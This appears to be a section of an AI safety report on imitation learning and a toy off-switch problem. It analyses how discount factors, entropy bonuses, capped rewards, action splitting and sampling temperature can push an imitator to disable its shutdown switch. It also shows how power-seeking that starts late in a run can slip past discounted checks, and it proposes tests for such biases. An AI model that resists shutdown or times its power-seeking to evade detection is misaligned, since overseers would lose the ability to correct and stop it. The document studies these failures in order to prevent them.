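The discount factor affects how much the imitator gains from staying on, and it also affects which differences from the demonstrator count. Two stationary policies that match exactly at γ = 0.9 also match at 0.99, because they are the same throughout the visited region, and that region is the same for every γ between 0 and 1. (Mixed groups of demonstrators are an exception.)

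An approximate match at one discount factor can be a very poor match at another. With γ = 0.99, the steps from 500 onwards carry 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of the total weight, or 0.66%. Consider the variant where the machine keeps running with the switch within reach, and suppose that the demonstrator never touches the switch and the machine's inputs include a clock. An imitator copies the demonstrator perfectly for the first 500 steps and then always disables the switch. The total variation distance between their normalized occupancy measures is only 0.0066. But over 10,000 steps, the imitator spends 95% of its time in the POWER state.

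The general bound on extra power-seeking still holds, but it limits only the discounted share of time. A perfect discriminator given one pair at a time, weighted by γᵗ, would identify the pair's source correctly only 50.3% of the time. The imitator could behave this way without a clock by responding to anything that changes late in a run, such as the amount of resources it has gathered.

Raising γ gives late steps more weight but also increases the survival bonus. The table shows both effects. The middle column is for the case where shutdown ends the episode, the reward is −log(1 − D), and the demonstrator disables the switch 10% of the time.

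| Discount factor | Rate of disabling at which the choices balance | Weight of steps from 500 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.5% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 69% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 99.99% | 0.66% |
| 0.999 | over 99.99% | 61% |

Lowering the discount factor γ to weaken the survival bonus would therefore make late power-seeking harder to detect. Correcting the treatment of OFF is better because it removes the bonus at every value of γ and lets the designer raise γ.

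But there are practical reasons to keep γ low. Orsini and colleagues found that the discount factor was one of the most important settings, and that values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on all their tasks. At 0.97, 99% of the weight falls within the first 152 steps. A shorter horizon can also help when demonstrations are scarce. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) shows that a shorter horizon limits the complexity of the policies that training can produce, which reduces overfitting. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) studies lowering γ to cope with errors from small data sets. Both papers study how well a machine imitates from limited data, and the best horizon for that may be too short to show what the machine does late in a long deployment.

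Real training often gives late steps more weight than the theory implies. Orsini and colleagues trained the discriminator on imitator pairs drawn uniformly from stored runs, so a pair from step 400 counted as much as one from step 4. This makes late power-seeking easier to catch if it happens before the practice run ends. If every practice run stops after 1,000 steps, training gives no weight to what the imitator does at step 1,001.

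### Testing for both effects

Designers can test for a survival bonus by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 and training the imitator without demonstrations, as Kostrikov and colleagues did with Hopper. If the imitator learns to avoid shutdown, the software's handling of episode endings is rewarding it for staying on. AIRL's reward is zero everywhere when the output is 0.5, so designers using AIRL should repeat the test with the output fixed somewhat above and then somewhat below 0.5. If the imitator avoids shutdown when the reward is positive and accepts it when the reward is negative, the software has the bias.

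Detecting late power-seeking requires much longer runs. Designers should let the imitator run for as long as they expect to deploy it, record the step at which it first disables the switch in each run, and compare the results with equally long recordings of the demonstrator. They should count every step equally. In the 500-step example, any run of more than 500 steps would reveal the problem. If the imitator never disabled the switch in 300 independent runs, designers could be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about 1% of runs of that length.

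When full-length runs are too expensive, designers can start the imitator from states recorded late in the demonstrations, with clocks and resources set to match. They can also train a new discriminator only on pairs from after step 500. In the example, it could tell the imitator from the demonstrator perfectly, because the imitator would be disabling the switch or already in the POWER state while the demonstrator was still working. If no demonstrations last that long, designers can still count how often the imitator disables the switch, but they won't know how often the demonstrator would have.

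## How an entropy bonus can reward keeping options open

An entropy bonus can reward a machine for avoiding shutdown even when the software handles episode endings correctly, because the bonus rewards unpredictable choices and a machine in OFF has no choices to make.

### Discounted causal entropy

The entropy in GAIL's objective is the discounted causal entropy,

H(π) = E[Σₜ −γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

At each step, the policy earns the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action it took. An action with probability 1 earns nothing, and an action with probability 1/4 earns log 4, about 1.39. "Causal" means that each probability depends only on what has happened so far.

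In the shutdown problem, OFF has a single action, so it adds no entropy however long the machine stays there. A machine that chooses evenly among the four actions in the POWER state gains 1.39 in entropy at every step, for a total of 9 log 4, or 12.48, over a run. The choice in ON can add at most 0.69. Nearly all the available entropy therefore comes after the machine disables the switch, and a machine that maximized entropy alone would disable it with odds of 4⁹ (262,144) to 1.

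The bonus rewards using options unpredictably, which isn't quite the same as having them. A machine that disabled the switch and then repeated one action forever would get no entropy bonus in the POWER state, although that state would still score 4/5 on Turner's measure.

### Strict matching and a penalty for mismatch

When training enforces an exact match as a strict constraint, as in Ho and Ermon's Corollary 3.2.1, the entropy term changes nothing, because only one occupancy measure satisfies the constraint. Practical methods replace the constraint with a penalty, and the policy then minimizes

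d(imitator, demonstrator) − λH(π)

where d measures the difference between the two occupancy measures. Ho and Ermon first write this with λ = 1 and later make λ adjustable for GAIL.

Any positive λ moves the shutdown machine away from the match. Close to the match, a tiny increase in disabling barely raises the penalty, but it raises entropy in proportion to the increase. The size of the move is easiest to calculate when d is the KL divergence of the imitator's occupancy measure from the demonstrator's, with occupancies that add up to 10.

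1. Let p be the imitator's probability of disabling the switch. Every state-action pair on the disabling path has p/0.1 times the demonstrator's occupancy, and every pair on the accepting path has (1−p)/0.9 times.
2. The divergence is therefore 10 × [p log(p/0.1) + (1−p) log((1−p)/0.9)].
3. The entropy is 9p log 4 plus the entropy of the choice in ON.
4. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

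(10 + λ) log(p/(1−p)) = −10 log 9 + 9λ log 4

The first term on the right pulls the machine towards the demonstrator's odds of one to nine, and the second pulls it towards the POWER state. The table gives the solution for several weights, and another column is for the divergence that GAIL uses. That column uses Ho and Ermon's definition, which sums the two KL divergences from the average instead of taking their mean.

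| Entropy weight λ | Rate of disabling, KL divergence | Rate of disabling, GAIL's divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 10.01% | 10.03% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 13% |
| 1 | 30% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 89% |

GAIL's divergence restrains the imitator less than the KL divergence does because it penalizes large excesses less. The difference is greatest when the demonstrator never disables the switch. The KL divergence is then infinite for any imitator that ever disables it, so the imitator's rate stays at zero whatever λ is. With GAIL's divergence, the best solution disables the switch 58% of the time at λ = 1 and practically never at λ = 0.1.

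The bonus increases rare behaviour by a larger factor than common behaviour. If the demonstrator disables the switch in one run in 1,000, a weight of 1 raises the rate to 0.58% even with the KL divergence, which is nearly six times the original. The same weight only triples the 10% rate.

These numbers hold if training credits an action with all the entropy that comes after it, as Ho and Ermon's formula for the entropy gradient does. But many implementations of proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reward only the entropy of the current choice. In the shutdown problem, that version of the bonus would push the choice in ON towards an even split but give no credit for the choices available later. With λ = 1 and the KL divergence, the rate would be 12% instead of 30%. Two systems with the same nominal entropy weight can therefore differ greatly in how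 much they reward staying on.

### The penalty that has to cancel the bonus

Even in the strict case, the incentive to stay on remains, but the learned costs cancel it. With λ = 1, disabling the switch must cost 14.7 more over a run than accepting shutdown. Of this difference, 12.5 offsets the entropy available in the POWER state, and the remaining 2.2 (log 9) produces the demonstrator's 9-to-1 odds of accepting shutdown. The cost function that gave an exact match earlier meets this requirement, with an expected cost of 14.78 for always disabling and 0.11 for always accepting.

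An error in this large penalty can greatly change how often the machine disables the switch. If training learns a penalty that is 20% too small, the machine disables the switch 68% of the time. If the penalty is 20% too large, the rate is 0.6%. If the two errors are equally likely, the average rate is 34%, more than three times the demonstrator's.

Longer horizons leave less room for error in the penalty. With γ = 0.9, the penalty can fall short by about 15% before the machine disables the switch half the time. With γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 1.6% has the same effect. The required penalty is then 139, of which the demonstrator's preference still accounts for only 2.2, so the designers are relying on a small difference between two large quantities.

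Limits on the learned costs can make the cancellation impossible. Ho and Ermon point out that scaling the set of permitted cost functions changes the strength of the entropy term. Suppose the cost of each step must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest possible difference between the two paths is then 10, which is less than the entropy in the POWER state. With λ = 1, the best imitator the procedure can produce disables the switch 92% of the time. A designer who caps learned rewards to keep training stable should check that the entropy weight is small enough for the cap.

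### How the count of actions changes the result

The size of the bonus depends on how the designers divide behaviour into actions. Suppose they split each of the four actions in the POWER state into four with the same effect, and the demonstrator uses all sixteen equally often. The machine can do nothing new, but with λ = 1 and the KL divergence, its rate of disabling the switch rises from 30% to 57%.

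An entropy bonus can also reduce power-seeking. If OFF has four actions and the POWER state has one, the same weight lowers the rate from 10% to 4%. Giving OFF sixteen harmless actions while the POWER state keeps its four has the same effect, as in the version of Thorstad's Dreamland that fits this problem. An entropy bonus therefore doesn't inherently favour power. It does so when powerful states offer more distinct actions than shutdown does. This will usually be true of a real off switch, because a machine that is off can't act.

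The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so the sign of the bonus can depend on the units used for a robot's continuous controls. A motor command spread evenly between −1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.69, but the same command expressed on a scale from −0.25 to 0.25 has an entropy of −0.69. If shutdown ends the episode and counts as zero, the bonus rewards staying on with the first scale and shutting down with the second, in much the same way as the survival bonus.

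One remedy is to measure entropy relative to a default policy, which turns the bonus into a penalty for moving away from the default. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, show that this change removes the preference for states with many actions, even when the default is to choose evenly among the available actions. In the shutdown problem, a default of even choice gives a rate of 12% with λ = 1, because the machine no longer gains from the four actions but still has a reason to choose more evenly in ON. If the default is the demonstrator's policy, the rate stays at 10%. But the designers don't have that policy, and a cloned copy would introduce errors.

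### Entropy weights in practice

The weights in the original GAIL experiments were far too small to matter in the shutdown problem, where even 0.01 would raise the rate of disabling only from 10% to 10.3%. Ho and Ermon used a bonus on only one task, the reaching arm. With four demonstrations, the average score was −67 without a bonus, −32 with a weight of 0.001 and −47 with a weight of 0.01, while the demonstrator averaged −4. With 11 demonstrations, the average was best without a bonus. The scores varied widely between runs, so these results are weak evidence about which weight is best.

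Some current systems don't use a fixed entropy weight. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that includes future entropy in its estimates of how good an action is, often adjusts the weight during training to keep the policy's entropy near a target. Researchers also use it for imitation, as in the 2025 work on walking robots. When the weight adjusts automatically, designers need to compare its final value with the scale of the learned reward. The scale matters because some software averages the imitation loss over steps. In the shutdown problem, if the software divides the divergence by 10 but leaves the entropy as a total over the run, a weight of 0.1 has the effect of a weight of 1.

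### Systems driven by entropy alone

Researchers have also studied what happens when there is nothing to imitate and entropy is the whole objective. The best-known proposal comes from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, define the causal path entropy S of a system's present state as the entropy of all the paths it might follow over a fixed future period. They then apply a force

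F = T∇S

which pushes the system in the direction that increases the diversity of its future paths, with a strength set by T.

In simulations by Wissner-Gross and Freer, this force moved a particle to the centre of its box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. In a third simulation, a disc knocked a smaller disc into a narrow tube, releasing an object trapped inside. In the last, two discs in separate compartments pulled on a string together, bringing an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that the same process might underlie adaptive behaviour in general.

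People soon connected the idea to worries about AI. Gizmodo presented it as a possible explanation of how a world-dominating superintelligence could arise. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses the theory in a more conventional argument, that an agent with almost any goal will increase its own future options and reduce those of its competitors, as a good player does in the board game Othello.

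Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, calculates that when random noise has the same strength everywhere, the path entropy is the same from every starting point, at least in discrete time. There is then no force, so the theory can't explain the particle or the pole. In continuous time the entropy becomes infinite. The natural replacement is an entropy relative to some reference behaviour, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, claims to have published the main relations a decade earlier. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis criticized the work in the *New Yorker*. The science writer Philip Ball at first objected to their criticism, but Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, concluded that they were mainly criticizing the claims Wissner-Gross had made for his start-up, Entropica, and that the paper itself was fairly sober.

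Kappen allows one exception that bears on shutdown. If a system can run into absorbing walls, its path entropy does depend on where it starts, and the resulting behaviour comes entirely from avoiding the walls. OFF is such a wall. But path entropy as the physicists define it is the same for OFF and the POWER state in the shutdown problem, because the machine stays put in both and each has only one possible path through states. The two differ only when the measure counts actions.

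Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose the maximum occupancy principle, which holds that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards are only means to keep moving. In its simplest form, the objective is exactly the discounted causal entropy H(π), with no other reward. They note that such an agent avoids absorbing states where only one action is available, and describe this as an implicit survival instinct.

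Their simulations show that this can produce purposeful behaviour. In a grid of four rooms, an agent that needed food to move explored every room but headed straight for food when its energy ran low. A simulated mouse learned to lure a cat around an obstacle and then reach the food behind it. A four-legged robot, trained by soft actor-critic with a reward of zero at every step, learned to stay upright, walk and sometimes jump, because the episode ended if it fell. An agent trained on a plain survival reward also stayed upright but hardly went anywhere.

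The results support the claim that an entropy objective can reward an agent for staying operational even when it has no goal that requires it, but they don't show a drive for control over others. In one experiment, an agent could move freely around an arena and open or close a fence that confined only its pet. When the objective included the unpredictability of future states, including the pet's position, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time. Without that term, it left the fence open about half the time. Whose options an entropy-seeking agent protects depends on what its designers include in the state.

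*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats the maximum occupancy principle as one of a family of objectives that maximize entropy under constraints. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't see everything relevant. Its agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners and learns whether a source is full only by going there. It moved back and forth between the two sources, while agents built on two rival theories mostly stayed near one. As in the shutdown problem, running out of energy has a value of zero because it ends all further choice. All of these agents maximize entropy with no competing objective, so they correspond to a very large λ, whereas an imitator with a weight of 0.001 gives entropy far less influence.

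### Sampling temperature

Designers also often change an imitator's policy after training. Language models usually have a temperature setting τ, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged. A temperature below 1 moves the policy away from an exact match by making it more predictable, whereas an entropy bonus makes it less predictable.

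If the demonstrator disables the switch 10% of the time, halving the temperature lowers the machine's rate to 1.2%, because 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81) = 0.012. But if the demonstrator disables it 60% of the time, halving the temperature raises the machine's rate to 69%, and at a temperature near zero the machine would disable the switch every time. Low temperature exaggerates whatever the demonstrator usually does. It can't be relied on to undo an entropy bonus either. With the KL divergence, halving the temperature lowers the 30% rate at λ = 1 to 15%, but raises the 56% rate at λ = 2 to 62%.

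The effect of lowering the temperature also depends on how the choice is divided into actions. Suppose the machine accepts the switch 40% of the time and disables it 60% of the time, using each of four methods 15% of the time. If accepting and the four methods are five options in a single choice, halving the temperature lowers the total rate of disabling to 36%, because accepting is the most likely single option. If the machine first decides whether to disable the switch and then picks a method, halving the temperature raises the rate to 69%. A language model chooses one token at a time, so the order in which it words a decision can affect what it decides.

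Lower temperature can also make an imitator better at a task than anyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict the next character in records of human chess games from Lichess. The networks saw no board, rules or player ratings. The researchers trained each network only on games between players below a maximum rating, then tested it against the chess program Stockfish, with 100 games at each of three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

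The proposed explanation is that sampling at a temperature close to zero acts as a majority vote among players. It picks the most common move in a position, which is often better than a particular player's move because players make different mistakes. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a small share of positions, where a blunder can decide the game. The vote can't remove a mistake that most players share.

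Zhang and colleagues also study an idealized setting where all demonstrators face the same situations equally often. They prove that without the vote, an imitator that reproduces the demonstrators' average behaviour at a temperature of 1 can't score higher than the best of them. The proof works for any score, including one that counts disabling the switch, so such an imitator can't be more power-seeking than its most power-seeking demonstrator. The mixed group that left the machine running falls outside this setting, since the people who had already disabled the switch no longer faced the choice.

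Following the majority can reduce or increase power-seeking. If nine people in ten accept shutdown and the tenth disables the switch, a policy that follows the majority always accepts shutdown. If most people would take extra resources when nobody objects, the same policy always takes them. Higher skill is a separate concern, because Cohen and Hutter's reassurance is strongest for imitators with roughly human abilities. But a rating of 1500 is ordinary for a club player, so the experiment shows an imitator outplaying the people in its data, not people in general.

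In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of errors skill denoising and treat it as one of three ways a model can outperform its sources. In skill selection, the model draws on whichever source is good at the task at hand, and in skill generalization it does something none of the sources could do. They study all three with simulated experts, each of whom knows part of a network of facts, and find that several kinds of variety in the data help. Selection and generalization don't depend on averaging away mistakes, so a model may exceed its demonstrators' abilities even if the temperature is kept at 1.

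Designers should compare the imitator with its demonstrator at the temperature they plan to use. An imitator that matches perfectly at temperature 1 has a different occupancy measure at 0.5. An action it takes 60% of the time at 1 could rise to 69% at 0.5, and a test run only at 1 would miss the change.
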